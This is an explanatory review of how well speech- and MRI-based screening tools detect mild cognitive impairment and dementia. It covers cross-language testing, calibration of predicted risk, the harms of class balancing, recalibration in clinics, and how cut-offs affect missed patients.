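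A score combining all five correlated with the MMSE in every language (correlations of 0.26 to 0.46), accounting for roughly 7% to 21% of the variation in MMSE scores. The number of objects described did about as well alone (0.27 to 0.42). The trial had no healthy participants, so it could not test whether speech distinguishes patients from healthy people. These figures show only that speech varies with severity among patients. The researchers work for Cambridge Cognition, which develops digital cognitive tests, and Vivoryon Therapeutics, the drug's developer.

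### Other languages left out of training

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025) developed a tool on English ADReSSo recordings and tested it on Chinese speakers from their own cohort (*An Automatic and Speech‐based Cross‐Lingual Classification Framework for Early Screening*). It classified 74% of them correctly, with an AUC of 0.75. Wu and colleagues do not report how many people they tested or what share were impaired, so it is unclear how much better 74% is than giving everyone the same label. Luz and colleagues report that in an earlier challenge, where tools trained on English were tested on Greek, the best entries distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition with accuracies of 69% to 87%.

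A larger comparison shows that accuracy figures can be misleading when the same languages appear in training and testing. Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) pooled English, Spanish, Chinese and Greek recordings in *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection*. Standard speech networks identified Alzheimer's disease with 86% to 96% accuracy when the training and test sets both included all four languages. Accuracy fell to between 62% and 66% when the team left the test language out of training.

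Their own method recovered much of the loss, reaching 87%. It combines sound with a transcript and adds a component that predicts the language from the network's internal values. Training rewards the network when that prediction is wrong, which favours features that do not reveal the language. The 87% is the best result from several pairings of speech and text networks, so a pairing chosen in advance might do worse.

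Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech*, tested a classifier that uses only transcripts. Leaving a language out of training lowered the F1 score for that language from 85% to 76% in English, 82% to 71% in Arabic and 82% to 61% in Hindi. But the Arabic and Hindi transcripts were translations of American patients' descriptions from the Pitt corpus, so they don't show how Arabic or Hindi speakers with dementia talk.

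The 96% score in Chinese does not show that the classifier can distinguish people with dementia from healthy people, because the Chinese test set contained no healthy speakers. A program that labelled everyone as having dementia would have scored 100%.

### MCI in the TAUKADIAL challenge

The TAUKADIAL challenge is about MCI instead of dementia. Its training and test sets both contain English and Chinese speech, so it tests whether one tool works in both languages, but not whether a tool works in a language it was not trained on.

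The organisers' own classifier had a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on the test set, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% (guessing) to 69%. They tried seven combinations of features and reported the best test result. The same combination scored only 51% in cross-validation, so its test result may have been luck. The two combinations that did best in cross-validation, at 66%, fell to 55% and 53% on the test set. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in several other teams' work, with test results below 60%.

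The second-place entry, described in *Multilingual Prediction of Cognitive Impairment with Large Language Models and Speech Analysis* (Agbavor and Liang, 2024), did much better. It reached 81.8% with separate models for English and Chinese, compared with 61.2% for one model that did not distinguish between the languages. The test set had only 40 people, so the 81.8% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The separate models also combined votes from several classifiers, which could explain part of the improvement.

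Agbavor and Liang trained classifiers on English and tested them on Chinese, and vice versa. In both directions, the classifiers performed poorly compared with those trained and tested in one language. However, the tests within each language trained on two pictures and tested on the third, and every participant had described all three. Unless the researchers also put different people in the training and test sets, the classifier could recognise speakers from its training data. This may be why the AUC within Chinese was 0.99, and it would exaggerate how much performance drops when the language changes.

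### The ki:elements speech score

The German company ki:elements has tested its speech score for cognition in more languages than most developers have tested theirs. The person being tested learns a word list and names as many animals as possible in a minute, usually by phone or in an app. Software transcribes the answers and measures features such as pauses, the number of correct words and how the person groups related animals. It turns these into scores for memory, executive function (planning and mental control) and processing speed, and then into one overall score. A low score suggests impairment.

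In *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment Using a Machine Learning Classifier*, Schäfer, Mallick and colleagues (2023) trained one classifier on 121 Dutch memory-clinic patients, 52 of them with MCI, and another on 404 Swedes aged 75, 48 of them with MCI. They then tested each classifier on both groups.

| Classifier | AUC on Dutch patients | AUC on Swedish participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Dutch patients | 0.77 | 0.81 |
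| Trained on Swedish participants | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Oddly, both classifiers did better on people from the other country. An easier test group cannot explain this, because the foreign classifier outperformed the local one on the same people in both the Dutch and Swedish groups.

The more likely cause is leave-one-out cross-validation, the method used within each group. The researchers set one person aside, trained the classifier on everyone else, scored that person and repeated this for the whole group. Setting aside a Dutch patient with MCI leaves 51 impaired people among the other 120 (42.5%), while setting aside an unimpaired person leaves 52 (43.3%). The classifier's baseline estimate of impairment is therefore slightly lower when it scores an impaired person.

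*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that this can lower the measured AUC. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUC of 0.5, one common type of model averaged 0.23. Correcting the problem raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81 across 49 real data sets, but by about 0.02 or less in four published medical analyses. The effect could therefore explain some or all of the gaps of 0.04 and 0.08 in the table. Chance may also contribute, since each group had only about 50 people with MCI.

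Balanced accuracy supports this explanation. It was 0.74 and 0.76 within the home groups and 0.77 in both tests abroad, so the gap almost disappears. The AUC ranks scores from hundreds of slightly different models together, while balanced accuracy uses only each model's yes-or-no classification.

The Swedish and Dutch results also have problems. The Swedish MCI labels came from test scores, including delayed recall of the same kind of word list the tool uses. Schäfer's team excluded delayed recall from the tool's inputs, but people who learn a list badly also tend to recall it badly later. In the Dutch group, people with MCI were on average eight years older than the others.

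The classifiers also received only four summary scores, after other software had processed the speech. Their success shows that a rule for interpreting those scores can carry over from Dutch to Swedish, but it doesn't show that the whole tool would work in a language ki:elements had not prepared it for. Seven of the researchers work for the company, and three of those own shares in it.

The 2026 results cover 736 people in five European cohorts. König, Tröger and colleagues (2026), in *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials*, tested whether the score could distinguish impaired from unimpaired people. They also tested whether it could identify people whose spinal fluid showed abnormal amyloid or tau. These are the AUCs, with the two German cohorts combined:

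| Cohort | People | Cognitive impairment | Abnormal amyloid | Abnormal tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 159 | 0.70 | n/a | n/a |
| Sweden, primary care | 415 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Barcelona | 85 | n/a | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Scotland | 77 | n/a | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The Swedish result is relevant to family doctors because the participants had consulted primary care about cognitive symptoms. But 114 of the 283 impaired people had dementia, not MCI. The AUC for the whole impaired group is an average of the AUCs for MCI and dementia, weighted by the number of people in each. If the score detected dementia with an AUC of 0.90, its AUC for MCI would be about 0.77. The tool's word list also came from the test battery that specialists used in diagnosing MCI, which probably raised the agreement between the tool's results and the specialists' diagnoses.

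In Scotland, the score did not differ significantly between people with a CDR of 0 and those with a CDR of 0.5, but only ten people were in the second group. The confidence interval for amyloid there was 0.34 to 0.74, so the score may be no use for detecting abnormal amyloid. Even a good biomarker result would not show that the tool detects MCI, because some people with abnormal amyloid have normal cognition and many people with MCI have no sign of Alzheimer's disease.

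Four of the researchers work for ki:elements, and a fifth has received research support from it. The company keeps the full method for calculating the score secret, so outsiders can test the tool but not rebuild it.

### Separating the language from the clinic

The difference between 0.70 in Germany and 0.82 in Sweden does not show that the score works better in Swedish. The Swedish participants used an app in a clinic with staff to help, while the Germans took the test by phone. The German cohorts included no one with dementia and averaged around 15 years of education, compared with 10 to 12 in Sweden. Statistical adjustment alone can also change the result by a similar amount. In 132 people from one of the German cohorts, adjusting for age, education and sex raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.80 (Tröger, *Adjusting for Sex Improves the Screening Performance of a Digital Cognitive Assessment*).

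Accuracy can also drop within one language when the set of recordings changes. Li and Wu's Mandarin classifier had an AUC of 0.96 for MCI on recordings from one Chinese collection and 0.83 when they added a second collection.

Severity can also differ between language groups. In TAUKADIAL, the organisers recruited English speakers with memory concerns through advertisements and assessed them by video call, while a neurologist diagnosed the Chinese speakers with MCI, based partly on brain shrinkage on MRI. MMSE scores varied much more among the Chinese speakers (a standard deviation of 4.11, against 1.27 among the English speakers). The organisers' tool for predicting those scores had a typical error of 3.71 points in Chinese and 1.75 in English. Although the English error was smaller, it was larger than the error of about 1.27 points that would have come from guessing the average for every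 English speaker.

If the share of patients differs between languages, a classifier can gain accuracy just by recognising the language. In the collections that Girish's team used, 66% of the Greek recordings came from patients, compared with 56% of the English, 42% of the Chinese and 27% of the Spanish. A program that gave each recording the more common label for its language would be right 62% of the time, compared with 51% if it gave every recording the same label. The team balanced the groups to prevent this, but the Spanish speakers still read aloud while the English speakers described a picture.

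To measure the effect of language, a developer needs several clinics in each language, with impaired and unimpaired people at every one. The clinics should use the same recruitment rules, equipment and reference standard, and the groups should be similar in age, schooling and severity. The test could then go like this:

1. Train the classifier at some of the English-speaking clinics.
2. Test it on new patients from the same clinics. Suppose the AUC is 0.82.
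3. Test it at other English-speaking clinics. If the AUC falls to 0.77, changing clinics cost 0.05.
4. Test it at the Spanish-speaking clinics. If the AUC falls to 0.70, changing the language as well cost another 0.07.
5. Repeat the process in the other direction, starting with Spanish.

Clinics that serve speakers of both languages are especially useful because the rooms, staff and microphones are the same for both. One of Ikeuchi's English collections, from a research centre in Davis, California, also contains Spanish recordings, but too few to analyse.

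### Bilingual and second-language speakers

There is very little evidence about people who take the test in a second language. Pérez-Toro's team included only native speakers, and König's team required fluency in the language of the study. People fluent in Spanish or Catalan could join the Barcelona cohort, which probably included many who spoke both, but König's team does not report results by language or for bilingual people.

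Timing measures may be especially misleading for second-language speakers, who may pause to find a word because they learned the language late, not because their memory is failing. A classifier trained on native speakers cannot easily distinguish the two, so it might flag healthy immigrants too often. Transcription software may also make more mistakes when a speaker has an unfamiliar accent or switches languages mid-sentence.

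Recording bilingual people in both languages would help measure the problem. Each person's illness, schooling and age stay the same, so a consistent difference between the two scores must come from the language, the person's fluency in it or the version of the task. Half the participants should start in each language, because people often do better on a second attempt. The developer would also need to include people with and without MCI, and record how well each person speaks both languages and when they learned them. Until someone does this, a family doctor has no good basis for interpreting a high-risk result from a patient speaking a second language.

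## Does a predicted risk match the risk patients actually have?

Many screening tools output a number between 0 and 1, and a doctor who sees 0.30 will naturally read it as a 30% chance of impairment. That is correct only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 30 in every 100 patients with a score of 0.30 are impaired. A high AUC doesn't guarantee this, because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients. A developer could halve every score without changing the AUC.

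*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two heart disease risk calculators on two million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, so they ranked patients about equally well. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional risk threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 selected 110. A memory tool with the same fault would send many patients for tests because it overestimated their risk.

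### Measuring calibration

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 patients in a clinic and gives only three different scores.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Impaired | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 30% | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| 60% | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The AUC is 0.68, close to the AUC for MCI in the Dutch memory-clinic study. Patients with higher scores are impaired more often, but all three predicted risks are at least twice the risk patients actually have.

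The simplest check compares the average predicted risk (21%) with the share of patients who are impaired (10%). This detects general overestimation, but a tool could get the average right while predicting risks that are far too high for some patients and far too low for others.

The calibration intercept and slope say more. Both use log odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a risk p. To find the intercept, a statistician fits a to the test data in this equation:

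log odds of impairment = a + log odds predicted by the tool

The target is 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high. Here a is −1.0, so the best single correction is to multiply every patient's odds by e^−1.0, or 0.37. The slope, b, comes from a second equation:

log odds of impairment = a′ + b × log odds predicted by the tool

The slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low relative to the average. A common cause is overfitting, in which a tool learns random quirks of a small training set. A slope above 1 means the predicted risks are too close together. In the example, b is 0.73, so the predicted risks are too spread out as well as too high.

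The direction of a calibration slope is easy to misinterpret. In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Bondade (2026) used repeated cognitive tests and MRI measurements to predict which people with MCI would develop dementia. The model was trained on 330 people from ADNI's first phase. When tested on 411 people from later phases, it had an AUC of 0.88 and a calibration slope of 2.06. Bondade calls these predictions overconfident, but by Van Calster's definition, a slope above 1 means they were too moderate.

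The intercept and slope can only describe a straight-line relationship. Van Calster's team warn that both can be close to their targets while the predicted risks are still wrong over part of the range. A calibration curve can reveal this by plotting predicted risk against the observed share of impaired patients, usually with a smoothing method. A well-calibrated tool stays close to the diagonal. Even a perfect curve averages over everyone with the same predicted risk, so it can hide opposite errors in different groups.

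Curves also need a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without, which means testing about 2,000 people in a clinic where 10% are impaired. With fewer, chance can distort the curve substantially. If 20 patients each have a true risk of 30%, six of them should be impaired on average, but chance could easily make it anywhere from two to ten, putting that point on the curve anywhere from 10% to 50%. With 200 such patients, it would usually fall between 24% and 36%. The Chicago test of the New York speech tool had 179 patients in all, or about 18 in each of ten groups.

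For small data sets, Van Calster's team accept reporting only the intercept and slope, but these estimates are imprecise too. The slope of 0.73 in the example has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.94. With 200 patients in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.25 to 1.21, and the clinic could not tell whether the scores were too extreme or too moderate.

Two other measures summarise performance in a single number. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 for an impaired patient and 0 for an unimpaired one. Lower is better. The tool in the example ranks patients reasonably well, but it scores 0.106, which is worse than the 0.090 from assigning everyone a risk of 10% without using the tool. If the tool gave each group its observed risk instead, it would score 0.086.

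The Brier score measures ranking and calibration together, so a poor score could be due to either. It also depends on prevalence. If a tool assigns every patient the average risk, its Brier score is 0.09 when 10% of patients are impaired and 0.25 when half are, so a Brier score means little unless the prevalence is reported with it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across bins of patients grouped by predicted risk, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. In the example, the gaps are 5, 15 and 35 percentage points and the ECE is 0.11. The ECE doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, and it changes with the choice of bins. Chance also inflates it in small samples. With 20 patients in each bin and risks near 30%, a perfectly calibrated tool would typically have an ECE of about 0.08. A tool that gave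 all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help clinicians decide whom to test.

Some papers instead report a P value from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test because it relies on artificial groups, often misses miscalibration and doesn't identify its type.

### Correcting for a different prevalence

A tool trained on a set in which half the people were impaired will usually give risks that are too high in a clinic where 10% are. If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, there is an exact correction:

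corrected odds = predicted odds × (clinic odds ÷ training odds)

For a patient with a score of 0.80, it works like this:

1. The predicted odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4.
2. The training odds are 0.50/0.50 = 1, and the clinic odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111.
3. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.111 = 0.444.
4. The corrected risk is 0.444/1.444, or about 31%.

A score of 0.50 becomes a 10% risk of impairment, the same as the clinic's prevalence, and a score of 0.90 becomes a 50% risk.

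The correction requires only an estimate of the clinic's prevalence, but it assumes that the tool was calibrated on its training population. It also assumes that impaired and unimpaired patients in the clinic each get the same range of scores as the corresponding group in training, which is not true when the clinic's case mix differs from that of the training population.

The simple model used earlier for the spectrum effect also shows how far predicted risk can be from actual risk. Suppose the tool was perfectly calibrated on people with established Alzheimer's disease and very healthy controls, but the clinic sees people with MCI (10%) and ordinary patients without it (90%). The risks below use the same group averages as before.

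| Tool's score | Risk after the prevalence correction | Actual risk in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 28% |

The corrected risks are too extreme because the tool learned from people who were much easier to tell apart. A doctor would be too worried about patients with high scores and too reassured about those with low ones.

A change in measurement causes a different error. If a clinic's microphone makes everyone sound more impaired and doubles their predicted odds, a patient who should score 0.80 scores 0.89. After the prevalence correction, that patient's predicted risk is 47% instead of 31%.

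Correcting for local prevalence can move predicted risks in the wrong direction. Van Calster's team describe a model for blocked heart arteries developed on patients of whom 31% had the condition. In Innsbruck, Austria, 44% of patients had it, so the formula would have raised everyone's odds by about 75%. But the model was already overestimating risk there, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

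### Balanced training data

Developers often create a prevalence problem deliberately by balancing the training set so that half the cases are impaired. They do this because a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 may flag almost nobody when few people in the data set are impaired. To balance the set, they can discard records of unimpaired people (undersampling), duplicate records of impaired people (oversampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by blending the measurements of similar impaired people.

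Balancing the training data can make predicted risks much too high. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, trained models to recognise ovarian cancer on data in which 19% of the tumours were malignant. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing, but the calibration intercept was about 0.05 without it and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. This drop is close to what the prevalence formula predicts, since moving from 19% to 50% malignant multiplies the odds by 4.2, and the natural logarithm of 4.2 is 1.44.

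With a cut-off of 0.5, the ordinary model found 31% of cancers, while the balanced models found roughly 70% to 75%. Lowering the ordinary model's cut-off to 0.19 worked about as well and did not change its predicted risks.

The same thing happens with more complex models and real patients. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients, none of them about cognitive impairment. In one data set, where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, oversampling left a model's AUC at 0.83 but moved its calibration intercept from −0.20 to −3.27. It also raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162, which is worse than the 0.038 that would come from giving everyone a 4% risk. Across all ten data sets, balancing did not consistently improve AUC and generally made calibration worse.

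Researchers disagree about how easily recalibration can undo the damage resampling does to calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested two kinds of model on five public data sets. SMOTE did little harm, but undersampling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.008 to 0.395 in the worst case, where one class was 70 times as large as the other. The paper concludes that one round of recalibration removes the damage, reducing the ECE by up to 66%, but even that reduction would leave the worst case at about 0.13. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites simulations in which recalibration did not always work.

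According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, the prevalence formula can correct for undersampling but not for SMOTE, which adds artificial cases that change both the number of impaired people in the data and the range of their measurements. A developer should therefore say whether the training set was balanced and how. Speech tools trained on ADReSS need the same scrutiny even if the developer did no balancing, because the organisers had already balanced the dataset so that half the speakers were patients.

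### Recalibrating in a clinic

A clinic that has tested enough of its own patients can adjust the scores to match the outcomes it observed. Van Calster's team suggest starting with a new intercept, then fitting a new slope and, with enough data, a flexible curve. For the 1,000 patients in the first table, these adjustments would give the following risks.

| Original risk | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Flexible curve | Observed |
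|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 14% | 13% | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | 36% | 28% | 25% | 25% |

A new intercept shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount. This corrects the average predicted risk but leaves the highest predicted risk well above the observed 25%. It can also correct for the microphone that doubled everyone's predicted odds, which the prevalence correction could not do. This method needs the least data because it estimates only one number. But with 100 patients, ten of them impaired, the estimated correction to the odds could still be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. With 1,000 patients, the error could be about 25%.

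Fitting a slope as well narrows or widens the spread of the risks. This is essentially what machine-learning papers call Platt scaling. The clinic needs patients with a wide range of scores, because a slope estimated from people who all scored about 0.30 would be very unreliable. The earlier confidence intervals show that 200 patients, 20 of them impaired, would be too few to estimate the slope.

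Flexible methods include smooth curves and isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that can only rise. In the table, they match the observed risks perfectly, but they would also match any chance variation in the data. The suggested minimum for drawing a calibration curve, 200 impaired and 200 unimpaired patients, is also sensible for fitting one. A single family practice would struggle to find that many patients, so several practices with similar patients and equipment might have to pool their data.

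Whichever method it chooses, the clinic needs a reference-standard result for a sample drawn from all its patients. If doctors test only the people whom the tool flags, the clinic cannot tell whether the low predicted risks are correct. The clinic should also check the new risks on patients whose data it did not use to calculate them.

A new intercept or a positive new slope doesn't change the order of the scores, so recalibration can't fix poor ranking. The recalibrated tool in the example still has an AUC of 0.68. If a tool gives too much weight to some measurements and too little to others, the developer has to retrain it. The researchers in Innsbruck retrained their heart model using data from 4,888 patients.

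### How often researchers report calibration

*Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* (Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 62 studies that predicted which people with MCI would develop dementia. Only nine reported any measure of calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed ones. Seven of those nine included a calibration curve, and the researchers in all seven judged their models to be well calibrated.

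Six of those seven studies tested their models only on people from the data used to develop them. Van Calster's team point out that in such a test the average predicted risk will match the average observed risk almost automatically, so those six curves are weak evidence of how well predictions would match risk in a new clinic. The seventh, a 2019 study by van Maurik and colleagues, used data on 2,611 people from four sources, training on three and testing on the fourth. They reported good calibration and a concordance of 0.74 (a measure like the AUC that allows for the time until diagnosis).

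Vermeulen's review includes only models that predict dementia by combining several kinds of information, such as MRI and cognitive tests, so it does not cover the tools a family doctor would use to detect MCI. It also leaves out models that did no better than a single kind of information. There is less evidence about detection tools, but Wang and Zhong list calibration among the work speech researchers still have to do.

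The word "calibrated" in a paper's title does not always mean that the researchers checked the predicted risks. *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (2026) describes a speech study of 720 people in which the researchers used cognitive test results to revise unreliable diagnoses. This raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.83 on their own data, but F1 measures yes-or-no classifications and cannot show whether a predicted risk of 30% is correct.

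### Confidence and calibration in the Scottish scan study

Reel, Al-Wasity and colleagues (2026) use the word in another sense in *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI and linked healthcare data*. They collected brain scans that hospitals in Tayside and Fife had taken during ordinary care. Of the 518 people in the study, 259 were diagnosed with dementia one to six years after the scan. The other 259, matched to them by age and sex, did not develop dementia.

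The researchers trained a support vector machine and tested it by cross-validation. It had an AUC of 0.71 and classified 66.8% of people correctly, with a sensitivity of 58.3% and a specificity of 75.3%. These results are modest, but the scans came from various hospital scanners and the task was to predict dementia years ahead. Matching by age also meant the classifier could not succeed just by detecting signs of older age in the brain.

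The team used a method they call "confidence calibration", which treats a scan's distance from the classifier's boundary between the two groups as a measure of confidence. They set a minimum distance and calculated accuracy only for scans at least that far from the boundary. As they raised the minimum from 0 to 1, the number of scans classified fell from 518 to 5. At one setting, the classifier gave an answer for about 35% of scans and was right on about 80% of those.

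This shows that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on scans far from the boundary. That could be useful, because software that gives no answer in doubtful cases may be safer than software that always gives one. But these distances are not predicted risks. A distance of 0.6 does not mean a 60% risk, and multiplying every distance by ten would leave the same scans in the most confident 35% and the same 80% accuracy. To test calibration, the team would have to convert the distances into risks, then compare those risks with the proportion of people who developed dementia. The paper's main results include no such comparison.

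The 80% also depends on having one control for every case. Suppose the classifier's confident results are right for 80% of people who will develop dementia and 80% of those who won't. Its PPV is then 80% in the matched sample, but it would be 31% in a clinic where 10% of patients were going to develop dementia.

The study's 80% is certainly not a patient's chance of developing dementia. The researchers drew their sample from records in which 3,477 people had a dementia diagnosis and 99,105 never received one, a prevalence of 3.4%. At that prevalence, only about 12% of confident positive results would be correct. This figure may be too pessimistic, because patients whom doctors send for a brain scan probably have a higher risk than 3.4%.

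Assuming equal accuracy in both groups may also make the PPV estimate too high. At distances above 0.7, sensitivity reached 100% but specificity fell, so the remaining errors were false positives, which lower PPV most where most patients are healthy. The most confident 35% included only about 180 scans, so the 80% figure has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

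Bondade used conformal prediction, a more formal way to express confidence. For each person, the program answers "will develop dementia", "won't" or "could be either". It is designed to include the correct outcome at least 90% of the time, and it did so for 96.9% of people in the later ADNI phases. But "could be either" always counts as correct, so a program that gave this answer to everyone would score 100%. Readers therefore also need to know what share of patients got a definite answer. Even with that information, the 96.9% figure doesn't give any one patient's risk.

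Reel's team want to build a risk calculator that combines their scan result with age, family history and, where known, the APOE gene. Because they matched patients by age, their sample cannot show how age affects dementia risk, and age is one of the strongest influences on that risk. A 60-year-old and an 85-year-old could have scan results at the same distance from the boundary but very different chances of developing dementia. To turn that distance into a risk, the team would need dementia rates by age among patients who have scans, and would then need to test the calculator's calibration on unmatched patients.

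## How many impaired patients does a tool miss at its cut-off?

The share of impaired patients who score below a tool's cut-off can vary widely between clinics. Colonel and colleagues built a speech tool from recordings of primary-care visits. It missed 17% of impaired patients in New York and 32% in Chicago, although its AUC barely changed. Two other versions missed about half of the impaired patients in Chicago.

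### The patients in the study

Between August 2020 and December 2021, research coordinators wrote to a random selection of patients with upcoming appointments and then phoned them. Of the 2,894 people they contacted, 60% declined and 7% could not complete the eligibility questions in English. In New York, 787 patients, or 27% of those contacted, had a visit recorded and took the MoCA straight afterwards. Another 179 patients joined in Chicago under the same entry rules. EMJ's *Acoustic Analysis Shows Promise for Cognitive Impairment Screening* reports that the average age across both cities was 67 and that 21% of participants had a MoCA score low enough to count as impaired.

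PPV depends on that 21%, so it matters whether the figure is typical of an ordinary clinic. According to the preprint, the team duplicated the recordings of impaired patients in the training data, which does not change who took part. Psychiatric News reports instead that the researchers deliberately recruited extra impaired patients, which would make the 21% too high. The refusals are a more likely source of error, because people who suspect a problem may be either less or more willing to take a memory test. The team's assumed prevalence of 20% in primary care is not independent evidence, because it comes from an earlier paper on the same cohort.

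### Similar AUCs, different misses

The researchers built three versions of the tool on Whisper's internal features. The first used the untreated recording and had a cut-off of 0.25. The second silenced the stretches without speech, which the team calls noise reduction, and had a cut-off of 0.39. The third tried to isolate the patient's voice from the doctor's and had a cut-off of 0.28.

| Version | City | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
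|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | New York | 0.733 | 82.1% | 52.4% | 31.1% |
| Untreated | Chicago | 0.724 | 51.7% | 72.6% | 30.4% |
| Noise reduction | New York | 0.727 | 83.4% | 44.4% | 28.2% |
| Noise reduction | Chicago | 0.727 | 68.2% | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Patient's voice only | New York | 0.729 | 83.9% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Patient's voice only | Chicago | 0.701 | 49.4% | 73.6% | 30.4% |

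The study's headline AUCs, 0.733 in New York and 0.727 in Chicago, come from different versions. The team judged the noise-reduced version best for screening, but its advantage appears only in the Chicago results. In New York it had the lowest AUC, specificity and PPV of the three. A developer with only the New York data might well have chosen the untreated version, which missed 48% of impaired patients in Chicago.

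If every patient's score falls by the same amount, the AUC stays the same because the patients keep their order, but fewer of them reach the cut-off. The tool flagged about 61% of patients in New York and 42% in Chicago. Under the model used earlier for the spectrum effect, in which scores follow normal distributions, the noise-reduced results are consistent with a drop of about half a standard deviation for every Chicago patient, impaired or not.

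The study cannot show why scores were lower in Chicago. Rooms and accents may have differed. Chicago visits were also shorter, averaging 24 minutes compared with 30 in New York. Some of the scoring rules the team tried give extra weight to the 30-second segment that sounds most impaired, and a shorter visit has fewer segments that could score high.

Chance could also explain the fall in sensitivity from 83.4% to 68.2%, but it is an unlikely explanation for the rise in specificity or for the much larger fall on untreated recordings. The published percentages imply that only about 34 of the Chicago patients were impaired, which gives the 68.2% sensitivity a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 81%. By the same reasoning, the true AUC in Chicago could be from about 0.62 to 0.83. The preprint's interval for sensitivity is much narrower, 61.8% to 74.6%, apparently because it describes how results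 varied among copies of the classifier trained on different parts of the New York data.

### Where the cut-offs came from

All three versions had a PPV of 30.4% in Chicago. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs to give a PPV of about 30%. If they had used only New York patients to choose them, the New York PPVs should have been close together and the Chicago PPVs more scattered. The opposite happened, which suggests that the Chicago results influenced the cut-offs, although it could be a coincidence.

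In the preprint, the team calls the cut-offs "predefined" but does not say which city's patients it used to set them. News reports on the final paper do not specify this either. Dave (2026), in *Voice Analysis During Primary Care Visits May Help Detect Undiagnosed Cognitive Impairment*, dates the analysis to January–June 2025, more than three years after the recordings ended, so the team could have had both cities' data when it chose the cut-offs.

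If the cut-off came from New York alone, 68.2% is a fair estimate of the sensitivity a new clinic would get by using the tool as delivered. If the team adjusted the cut-off to the Chicago patients, the figure applies to a clinic that already has MoCA results for 179 people, and a clinic without such results could miss more impaired patients.

A clinic can set its own cut-off, just as it can recalibrate predicted risks. To measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, it would need about 60 impaired patients. To find them, it would have to give the MoCA to about 300 patients if 20% are impaired, or 600 if 10% are, whether or not the tool flagged them.

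### What happens to 1,000 patients

These are the results for 1,000 patients if the noise-reduced version performs as it did in Chicago.

| | 20% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired and flagged | 136 | 68 |
| Impaired and missed | 64 | 32 |
| Unimpaired and flagged | 291 | 328 |
| Unimpaired and not flagged | 509 | 572 |
| PPV | 32% | 17% |
| NPV | 89% | 95% |
| Share unimpaired before the test | 80% | 90% |

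At the lower prevalence, the tool still misses 32% of impaired people, but that is half as many people because half as many are impaired. False alarms rise slightly, so PPV drops to about 17%, close to the researchers' figure of 16%.

The NPV of 95% is only five percentage points higher than the 90% that a program would achieve by flagging nobody. A developer who advertises NPV should therefore report the prevalence beside it.

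For an individual patient, the more useful figure is how much a result changes the odds of impairment. A negative result multiplies the odds by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, which here is 0.318/0.636, or 0.5. A positive result multiplies them by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), or about 1.9. Suppose a daughter has noticed her mother repeating questions, and the doctor puts the mother's chance of impairment at 40%. After a negative result, her chance is still 25%, higher than the average patient's before any test, so the doctor should give her the MoCA whatever the software's result.

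### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A lower cut-off misses fewer patients but raises more false alarms. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them impaired, the New York error rates would give 33 misses and 445 false alarms, compared with 64 and 291 at the Chicago rates. The New York result has 31 fewer misses and 154 more false alarms, or about five extra false alarms for each miss avoided. It is better only if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

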